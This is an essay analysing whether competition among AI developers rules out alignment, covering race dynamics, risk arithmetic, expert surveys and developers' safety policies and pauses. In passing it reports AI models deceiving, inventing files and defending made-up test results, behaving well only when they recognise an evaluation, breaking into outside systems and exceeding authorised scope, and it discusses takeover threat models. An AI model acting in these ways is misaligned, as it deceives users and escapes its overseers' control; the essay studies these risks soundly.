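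The most useful objection was that the parties mistake a "suicide race" for an arms race. Companies do not poison their own staff to raise profits, so developers would stop if they understood that winning would kill them too. He replied that cutting corners still improves a company's position in the short term, and that competition can cause extinction without anyone knowingly choosing it.

The earlier example of two developers competing for a prize worth 10 shows where each side is right. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, rushing is the better choice even for a developer that understands the risk. Above about 17 percent, it no longer is if the developer trusts its rival to be careful. If rushing makes catastrophe certain, a developer that rushes gets −20 whatever its rival does, while a careful one gets 5 if its rival is also careful and −20 otherwise, so rushing never leaves a developer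 better off. The closer A. Nobody is to being right about the outcome, the less reason a developer that believes him has to race. His forecast therefore depends on developers continuing to disbelieve it, or caring much less about catastrophe than the example assumes.

### Technical difficulty and bad incentives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make an equally grim forecast for different reasons. They argue that sufficiently intelligent systems will develop goals of their own that conflict with ours, and that people would easily lose the conflict. They also cite competition, since companies and countries are racing to build such systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares think there is still time to change course, and they call for an immediate halt.

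The two arguments have different implications for a single developer with no competitors and plenty of time. The argument from incentives gives no reason to expect that developer to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect a disaster if the developer went ahead without solving the technical problem, and the "anyone" in their title includes such a developer.

If alignment were easy, in the sense that researchers knew a reliable method that had no drawbacks, nobody would have a reason to skip it and both arguments would fail. But a reliable method could still delay each new system by a year. The technical worry would then largely disappear, while the argument from incentives would be as strong as before.

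| Situation | What the technical argument predicts | What the argument from incentives predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable method, one developer | Catastrophe if it goes ahead | Nothing in particular |
| No reliable method, many rivals | Catastrophe if any of them goes ahead | Catastrophe |
| Reliable but costly method, many rivals | Little danger from those who use it | Catastrophe, because some will not use it |
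| Reliable method that costs nothing, many rivals | Little danger | Little danger |

The remedies differ as well. If incentives are the problem, fines and liability could make developers more careful without stopping development. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a halt makes more sense, because fines and liability would mainly give researchers more time, and a developer that spent generously on alignment could still fail.

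The writer A. Nobody argues both that alignment is unprofitable and that it is "technically impossible to achieve". But if no one could align a superintelligence under any conditions, competition would explain only why somebody built one anyway, not why it was misaligned.

His technical argument also has a problem. In the essay he says that an AGI will rewrite or abandon any goal that interferes with its efficiency. A reader asked what the efficiency would be for, and pointed out that a system that wants to achieve a goal has a strong reason not to change it. He uses the same reasoning himself to argue that the system will protect itself. The book chapter makes a better claim, that the system will pursue the goal it was literally given and not the one people meant. That could well happen, since people often state their aims badly, but it shows only that alignment is difficult, not that it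 is impossible.

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question also matters for the argument from incentives, because weaker systems might cause accidents that frighten governments into acting, or might help with alignment research and make it cheaper.

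### Whether careful developers fall behind

There is good evidence that competition rewards speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race, and warns that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety. But the paper advises the United States to put unilateral and cooperative safety efforts first, which makes sense only if some government can resist competitive pressure.

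The argument doesn't need the stronger premise that safety never benefits developers. One reader answered that AI companies already restrict what their systems will say because the public expects it, even though this somewhat reduces performance. So developers will make some sacrifices when others push them to, but the example doesn't show that they would make one as large as aligning a superintelligence might require.

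A developer with a lead can slow down considerably for alignment work without falling behind at once. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and alignment work slows it by 10 percent. A rival that does no alignment work gains one month every ten months, so it needs five years to catch up. If alignment work slows the leader by half, the rival needs only one year. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/t months, where t is the share of its pace that the leader gives up. If the leader expects the decisive system within three years, it can slow down by about 17 percent and still build it first.

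The leader's position improves if AI speeds up AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the hypothesis that AI systems could help build better systems, which would then help build even better ones. Suppose that capability therefore grows at a rate proportional to its square. A developer that starts 25 percent ahead can then slow its pace by up to 20 percent without its rival ever catching up. More generally, a developer that starts R times as capable as its rival can slow its pace by a fraction of up to 1 − 1/R. But the same acceleration would give a rival more reason to cut corners early, before the gap became too wide to close.

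These calculations help only when the careful developer is already ahead. A careful follower loses more ground the longer the race lasts, unless the leader makes a mistake. If several developers are level, any lasting slowdown from precautions puts the careful ones behind. The premise therefore fits a close race much better than a race with a clear leader. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can take full precautions when it is far enough ahead and enmity is low.

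The air pollution studies that Ricón cites found no race to the bottom. This suggests that competitors have sometimes put safety above winning, at least where the stakes are lower, and nobody claims that history shows they never have.

A. Nobody collected real cases as evidence for his premises, beginning with a December 2024 study in which Anthropic found that its model Claude 3 Opus could behave deceptively. The study supports his view that developers do not fully control their systems. It also shows that a company in the race paid researchers to look for faults in its own product, so competition had not eliminated spending on safety.

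### Whether one failure is enough

If each of n developers independently has a probability p of a catastrophic failure, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 41 percent. With ten developers it is 65 percent. To keep the total at 10 percent, each developer would have to keep its own risk to about 2 percent if there were five, or about 1 percent if there were ten. A developer could therefore consider its own risk tolerable while the whole field ran a risk that no developer would accept.

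The number of developers may also grow. In his essay, A. Nobody says that people with enough computing power could develop AGI in a basement. He admits that it takes enormous resources at present but expects the cost to fall. Fifty developers who each had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster would be about as dangerous as five who each had a 10 percent chance.

The formula assumes that failures are independent and that nothing stops them. The next table keeps each developer's own chance of failure at 10 percent and changes those assumptions. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured these probabilities.

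| Assumption | Catastrophe with five developers | With ten |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 41% | 65% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw that all of them share | 28% | 45% |
| There is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, and each developer then fails half the time; otherwise none fails | 19% | 20% |
| Every failure comes from one shared flaw | 10% | 10% |
| Failures are independent, and aligned systems stop half of them | 23% | 40% |
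| Failures are independent, and aligned systems stop nine in ten | 5% | 10% |
| One developer is first and, if its system works, halves the risk from each of the others | 27% | 43% |
| One developer is first and, if its system works, prevents all later failures | 10% | 10% |

Developers' failures would probably be correlated. Developers use similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers, so if one makes a mistake, others are likely to make it too. They also all face the same uncertainty about how hard alignment is. They might all succeed if it turns out to be easy, and most might fail if it is very hard. If failures are correlated in this way, the number of developers matters much less than the technical question Yudkowsky and Soares raise.

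Correlation lowers the chance that at least one system fails, but it raises the chance that they all fail. Five independent developers, each with a 10 percent chance of failure, would all fail only once in 100,000 times. If half of each one's risk came from a shared flaw, they would all fail about 5 percent of the time, leaving no aligned systems to help. If aligned systems can stop nine in ten isolated failures but none that come from a shared flaw, the total risk for five developers is about 7 percent with the shared flaw and 5 percent without it. Variety among developers therefore reduces the total risk if somebody can contain a failure and increases it otherwise.

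A. Nobody assumes that nobody could stop a superintelligence that escaped, and writes that the consequences would be irreversible if this happened "even once". Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect a superintelligence to crush humanity, but that is little evidence of how it would fare against other systems of similar ability. Aligned systems could, for instance, find weaknesses in software before a hostile system used them, or notice an attempt to acquire computers in secret. They might still lose, because an attacker needs only one weakness that they missed. Defence also requires at least one careful developer to have stayed near the front, so it would not help if careful developers always fell behind.

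A head start helps most when the first capable system is aligned and its developer uses it to protect everyone else. The main danger is then that the leader itself fails, and having five or ten rivals adds little to the risk. This holds only if the leader didn't cut corners to get ahead. If haste raised its chance of failure from 10 to 30 percent, the total risk would be at least 30 percent, even if the leader could prevent every later failure. A leader able to stop all its rivals would also have the kind of power that made Carlsmith uneasy about a pivotal act.

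One misaligned system could be enough, depending on what else exists when it appears. The premise is about a "sufficiently capable" system, which makes it close to true by definition, since a system that others can stop is not sufficiently capable. Proponents still have to show that somebody will build such a system before anyone can defend against it.

### How experts rate the danger from competition

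Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. Sixty-eight claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, meaning a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

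Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk could cause over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covers more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

Assuming that companies and governments continued their existing practices, the experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. This was among the highest ratings, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On the same assumption, they put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 12.0 to 21.6 percent). When they assumed that companies and governments would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest falls for any of the risks.

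The experts evidently thought that ordinary measures could do a lot about competition. But in the second scenario they had to assume that companies and governments would take those measures, so their answers don't show whether competition would allow it. According to the impossibility argument, it would not. Saeri and colleagues see a collective action problem here and consider voluntary action insufficient. They warn that self-regulation may fail, citing a 2026 report that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Competition can change a company's conduct even if the company only expects to fall behind. Even so, Saeri and colleagues think that regulation, liability and mandatory insurance could realign the incentives.

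The 16.6 percent figure is also not an estimate of extinction risk, because a financial loss of just over 100 billion dollars counts as a catastrophe on the study's scale. For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

The panel has weaknesses that its organisers acknowledge. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Only nine of the experts reported working for a frontier AI company, so most knew the competitive pressures from outside. When everyone on the panel chose their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The study is reasonable evidence that informed people take the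 danger seriously, but it is weak evidence about the danger's exact size and does not support the claim that disaster is close to certain.

### Impossible or only unlikely

The argument establishes that alignment is impossible under present incentives only if its premises hold without exception. Competition must always put careful developers at a disadvantage, every careful developer must eventually lose its lead, and the first failure must be impossible to contain. The evidence supports only claims about what tends to happen. Someone who was 95 percent sure of each of the five premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 77 percent sure of all five together. Doubt about the argument is not a reason for comfort, because the danger could still be grave if one premise were false.

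One reader objected that A. Nobody had shown only that extinction could happen, not that it would. A. Nobody replied that, given enough time, "could" turns into "will", as it does for a skyscraper built on sand. This is true if the risk stays constant. At 1 percent a year, the chance of extinction reaches 63 percent over a century and 99 percent over about 460 years. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never rises above about 2 percent. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that the danger will last. One such reason would be cheaper computing power, which would let more people build dangerous systems. Better alignment methods or stronger defences would reduce the danger.

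The premises do support a more modest conclusion. If alignment takes substantial resources and the race is close, good intentions will not make the field safe, even if most developers have them. Someone has to reduce the resources that careful development requires, penalize carelessness, or build defences that work when one developer fails. This conclusion is serious, but it applies only while incentives stay as they are, and it leaves open whether people can change them.

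In forum comments under the name funnyfranco, A. Nobody gives another reason for thinking the future is fixed, which is that he believes in a deterministic universe, where prior causes settle every event. He also says he keeps writing because you should "kick your feet and try" even when there seems to be no way out. Determinism does not make trying useless, because people's decisions, and the warnings that influence them, are among the causes of what happens next. To show that extinction is coming, he would have to show that these causes will be too weak to prevent it, and the five premises do not establish that.

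## The argument that competition can reward alignment

Dario Amodei argues that competition can push AI developers toward safety as well as away from it. In what he calls a race to the top, rivals raise their safety standards to match one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how he thinks this works. A responsible company publishes its safety methods, and other companies adopt them. Its good practices attract talented recruits, so rivals copy the practices to compete for staff. It also shares detailed analyses of the risks, which helps the public oversee the industry. One company could therefore lower the risk from other companies' systems as well as its own.

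Amodei describes the race to the top as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not as a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks the race to the top can counteract it. He admits one serious difficulty, which is that the leading company can do the most to improve the others' practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

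A leading developer's example therefore has to reduce risk by enough to offset the risk the developer adds by speeding up AI development. Suppose each extra year of safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe from the first very powerful system by a fifth. A developer that brings the system forward by a year then raises the risk by a quarter, and its example has to lower the industry's risk by more than 20 percent to produce a net benefit. Nobody has measured either effect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this is a bad trade because he thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company in second place can still lead others to improve.

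Some outside evidence about the acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, adds that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

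### Customers who pay for reliable systems

A company that uses AI to write software loses money when the system ignores instructions or invents results, so it has reason to pay more for one that doesn't. According to Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had optimised its models for businesses rather than for engagement. This could matter for alignment because a product that earns money by holding people's attention can profit from flattering them, while a firm that needs working code has little use for flattery.

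Anthropic depends heavily on such customers. Amodei said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of its revenue came from selling access to its models, often to companies that built them into their own products. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers. A company that talks a great deal about safety can therefore do well commercially. But its customers may have chosen it because its models were good at programming, and this evidence does not show whether safety influenced their choice.

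Customers also punish unreliable models. A programmer writing in Tech Trenches went back to Claude Opus 4.5 after its successor stopped following instructions, and describes users who found that Opus 4.7 invented files and defended made-up test results. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share prospectus, says that people disliked several of these models and that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45 percent that quarter, so the punishment was mild. Mowshowitz also mentions other causes of the struggle, including a strong rival model and a seasonal fall in use.

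*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it believed the market would reward reliable, trustworthy and secure systems. But in the same filing, Anthropic described the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

### What buyers can see

Customers can only pay for qualities they notice. If a model does something harmful once in every million tasks, a customer who gives it 10,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of seeing this happen. A developer that handles a billion tasks would have about a thousand cases in its records, so it could know about a fault that few customers had seen, and it would lose few sales by leaving it unfixed. A fault that appears only when a system has far more power than anyone has yet given it would not affect sales in time to prevent the harm.

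Safety tests help buyers only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic, in its prospectus, calls models' possible awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Suppose that one in five candidate models has harmful aims and a test catches half of those. Among the models that pass, one in nine still has harmful aims. If the harmful models learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, the share rises to one in five, but the developer can still advertise that its model passed.

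The market may therefore reward the appearance of alignment more reliably than alignment itself. The two often go together in ordinary work, since a model that looks careful at it for months usually is. They are most likely to differ when a system is capable enough to predict what its developers want to see, which is also when the difference matters most.

A customer's interests can also differ from everyone else's. A system that faithfully helps its user carry out a cyberattack satisfies the user, and safeguards that block such attacks may annoy honest security researchers. Some safety work protects people who buy nothing from the developer and can influence it only through the law, the press or the developer's conscience.

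Better disclosure would narrow the gap. Large customers could ask for independent audits, much as they already ask for audited accounts, and a developer with a good record would have reason to agree. But an auditor would need access to internal models and records of failures, and a customer would have to care enough about rare disasters to pay for the audit.

### Safety methods that rivals can copy

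Anthropic's best evidence for the race to the top is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk that ties the safeguards a model needs to its capabilities. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that Amodei hoped the policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding rules. Both happened to some extent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. They say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

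A more recent case is less clear. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* says the change echoes the written "constitution" with which Anthropic guides its models. The resemblance does not prove that OpenAI copied the idea, and the update also followed public scrutiny of OpenAI's security failures. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

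Copying reduces the alignment tax for everyone, because a rival that adopts a published method does not have to pay for the research. It also removes whatever advantage the method gave its inventor. A company that cared only about its market share might therefore prefer to keep its best safety methods secret, or let somebody else develop them.

One reason to publish anyway appears in Anthropic's prospectus. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes the company's warning that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. A developer that shares its methods reduces this danger to itself. But shared blame also weakens the incentive to be careful. If one company's accident hurt five developers equally, the company responsible would bear only a fifth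 of the industry's lost trust.

### Recruits and the press

Amodei's most specific evidence comes from hiring. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many of them joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks those candidates to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that, "almost without fail", the other companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

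This is plausible, but it is the recollection of a chief executive with an interest in the conclusion, and he names no practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates might cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice mattered to candidates.

The effect would have to be large to end a race on its own. In the earlier example of two developers, losing staff to a careful rival would work much like a penalty for rushing. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the lost staff would have to be worth almost half the prize for care to be the better choice whatever the rival did. Smaller losses could still lead a company to adopt a practice that puts it at almost no disadvantage.

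Researchers can use this influence only if they see a better employer to move to. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. A researcher who leaves the field altogether may embarrass every developer but does not give them a competitor to imitate.

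Another weakness of good publicity is that it mostly follows announcements. Reporters can describe a new policy on the day it appears, but carrying it out takes months and happens in private.

### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm even when its customers are satisfied. Insurers could strengthen this incentive by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and that its insurance might not be adequate.

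OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and raised another $81 billion in a November share sale. A $600 billion disaster would cost nearly three times that total. Shareholders could also lose the rest of the company's value, and that prospect might still make them cautious.

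Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and opposes any law that would weaken that liability. He also says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety.

### A developer with a lead

A developer that is well ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 24 February 2026), for example, promises that if the company is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

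Such a lead provides little time at present. Amodei estimates that the American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. A delay of six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. It also means losing more progress than it used to. If the whole field has sped up as much as METR estimates for Anthropic, it makes as much progress in six weeks in late 2026 as it did in twelve weeks a year earlier.

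A developer can also use the hope of being careful later to justify rushing now. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company must use AI to build better AI or lose to its rivals. A developer in that position will often conclude that it needs a slightly longer lead before it can slow down without falling behind.

### How much alignment costs

Some alignment work also makes the product better, so a developer gives up little or nothing by doing it. The revised Model Spec, for example, directs OpenAI's models to understand what users intend instead of following their instructions literally, and customers want that too.

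Safety research takes computing power and staff. Anthropic said that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Wang and Soni. If progress depended only on computing power and a rival did no safety research, a developer with a six-month lead could give up 6 percent of its pace and stay ahead for 100 months. Safety research at this level is therefore unlikely to decide the race. However, the figure comes from one company and one week, and nobody knows whether 6 percent is close to enough to align a much more capable system.

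The largest known losses come from delaying releases. In 2022 Anthropic finished training its first chatbot, Claude, and kept testing it instead of releasing it, partly because Amodei did not want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as later saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

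Anthropic also warned in its prospectus, according to the same commentary, that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, but this one matches what happened in 2022 and 2026. Competition gives developers good reason to make their models obedient and useful, and it seems to leave room to spend a few percent of research budgets on safety. But it puts much more pressure on developers to skip precautions that keep a finished model off the market for months.

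### Promises that gave way

As quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally stated that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outgrew the company's safety procedures. According to Williams and Freund, this 2023 version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor. The October 2024 version extended the exception to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

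Anthropic dropped another promise before it came due. In 2023 it committed to defining the safeguards for its fourth safety level, and the warning signs that would require them, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the current policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Its changelog lists the decision to drop the promise under March 2025, two months before the release.

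Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the implied pledge to pause. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the developer that paused could no longer contribute much to safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

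The company kept its existing safeguards. It turned several stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a commitment the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model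 had passed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also prefers an open retreat to a silent one, although he concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments.

OpenAI had adopted a similar exception on 15 April 2025 in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most dangerous models need. Fortune (2025) quotes the new clause, under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These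 conditions make the clause much narrower than critics sometimes suggest, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Conditional promises can sustain restraint in a race with many rounds, but the starting point matters. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's earlier policy began with strict safeguards and let the company lower them if rivals did not match them. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if all its competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe, or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted the new form, they could all keep their promises without any of them strengthening its safeguards first.

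Another clause in the new policy comes closer to a race to the top. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, provided it can do so at similar or lower cost. If developers adopted such clauses, inexpensive improvements would spread quickly, but expensive ones would still depend on some developer being willing to fall behind.

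Anthropic has since restored some of the caution in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An April 2026 revision added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and the July version keeps the sentence. Anthropic describes the change as mostly a clarification, and it leaves the company free to decide whether to pause.

### Pauses, delays and a shelved release

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In August, OpenAI paused two weeks of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) that prepares its models for release, and held back its largest planned run. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI did this because of a breach by one of its models and its finding that another model, Astra, might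 have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI said its stricter measures were not only a response to the breach.

The pause is some evidence that written policies can influence what a company does. The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards both during development and before release for any model that reached the critical level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. When Astra approached the threshold, the company stopped work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff would have to wait until their training runs met the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

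OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, saying it would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a finished model is a bigger sacrifice than postponing a training run. But a month later Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have lost one release without falling behind its competitors.

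On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Amodei called the delays costly.

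UA.News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related tasks, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also isolated the computers it uses to train sensitive models. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay. The staff changes may matter more than the dates, because those engineers could still be working on safety when pre-training begins.

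| Step | Stated reason | Followed the developer's own security incident? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds its first Claude, 2022 | More testing, and fear of starting a race | No | Probably billions of dollars |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | Danger to the public | No | Much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Astra's possible cyber capabilities, and a breach | Yes | Two weeks of one kind of training, and a hold on its largest run |
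| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | Need for additional safeguards | Yes | Lost training time |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in internal safety tests | Yes | One planned release |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November 2026 | Better security and alignment | Yes, though Amodei says none prompted it | At least six weeks, partly offset by smaller projects |

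### Reading an announced pause

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists several explanations for the pauses of that summer. The companies may have wanted to keep out competitors, reduce their spending before selling shares, or make the best of a shortage of computing power. They may also have been afraid of what they were seeing. A company can have several of these motives at once, and its announcement rarely shows which ones.

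A pause after an incident is easier to explain by self-interest. The developer already faces angry customers, possible lawsuits and attention from regulators, so stopping may be its least damaging option. Such a pause still supports Amodei's general claim, because it shows that visible failures can make rushing bad for business. It is weak evidence that the developer would stop for a danger that had not yet caused an incident. Anthropic's decisions about Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026 are better evidence of that, since Anthropic made both before any such incident and gave up a good deal by doing so.

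Outsiders cannot easily check the delay of November 2026. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Its author still believes that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has begun to admit independent evaluators, who could in principle confirm the dates and the 14-day rule, but he says the essay does not mention anyone checking the rule.

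The timing is suspicious but inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) submitted its first confidential draft for a share listing on 1 June, and its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. A show of caution might have reassured investors, but the company had told them before the listing that the delay was a risk to them. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

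Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. The rise gives supporters of the race to the top little evidence that the market rewards care, because index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches notes, and investors had known about the delay for a month. At most, it suggests that investors did not regard the six-week delay as a serious loss.

Such cases are hard to use as evidence. The race to the top works only if being careful is profitable, but then a developer that cares only about profit will make the same announcements as a sincere one. This would hardly matter if outsiders could verify what each company did, because safety depends more on conduct than on motives. Without verification, a company can get much of the reward just by making the announcement.

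Outside opinion of Anthropic's record is divided. Williams and Freund credit it with publishing risk reports in a structured way, which no other frontier developer does, but note that it still largely assesses its own work. According to Tech Trenches, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab. Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he now wants laws that would bind both Anthropic and its rivals.

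Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. A second delay would be more informative than the first, particularly if a competitor had released a stronger model in the meantime, because Anthropic would then be choosing to wait while it could see a rival gaining on it.

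## Whether rivals can restrain a technology together

A developer that waits alone may fall behind its rivals, so a long slowdown would probably require the leading companies and states to hold back together. Some people think this is hopeless because, in their view, no person or group chooses the course of technology.

### The view that the course of technology is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, defend this view in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, not a captain steering a ship, and argue that barriers can only delay the stream's arrival. They predict that AI systems will replace human workers entirely because these systems will outcompete tools that merely assist people.

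Barnett and colleagues base part of their case on the fact that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the same process for making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) similarly concluded from such cases that a rerun of history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. Barnett and colleagues add that Spain and the Aztec Empire both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies, although their peoples had developed separately for over 10,000 years.

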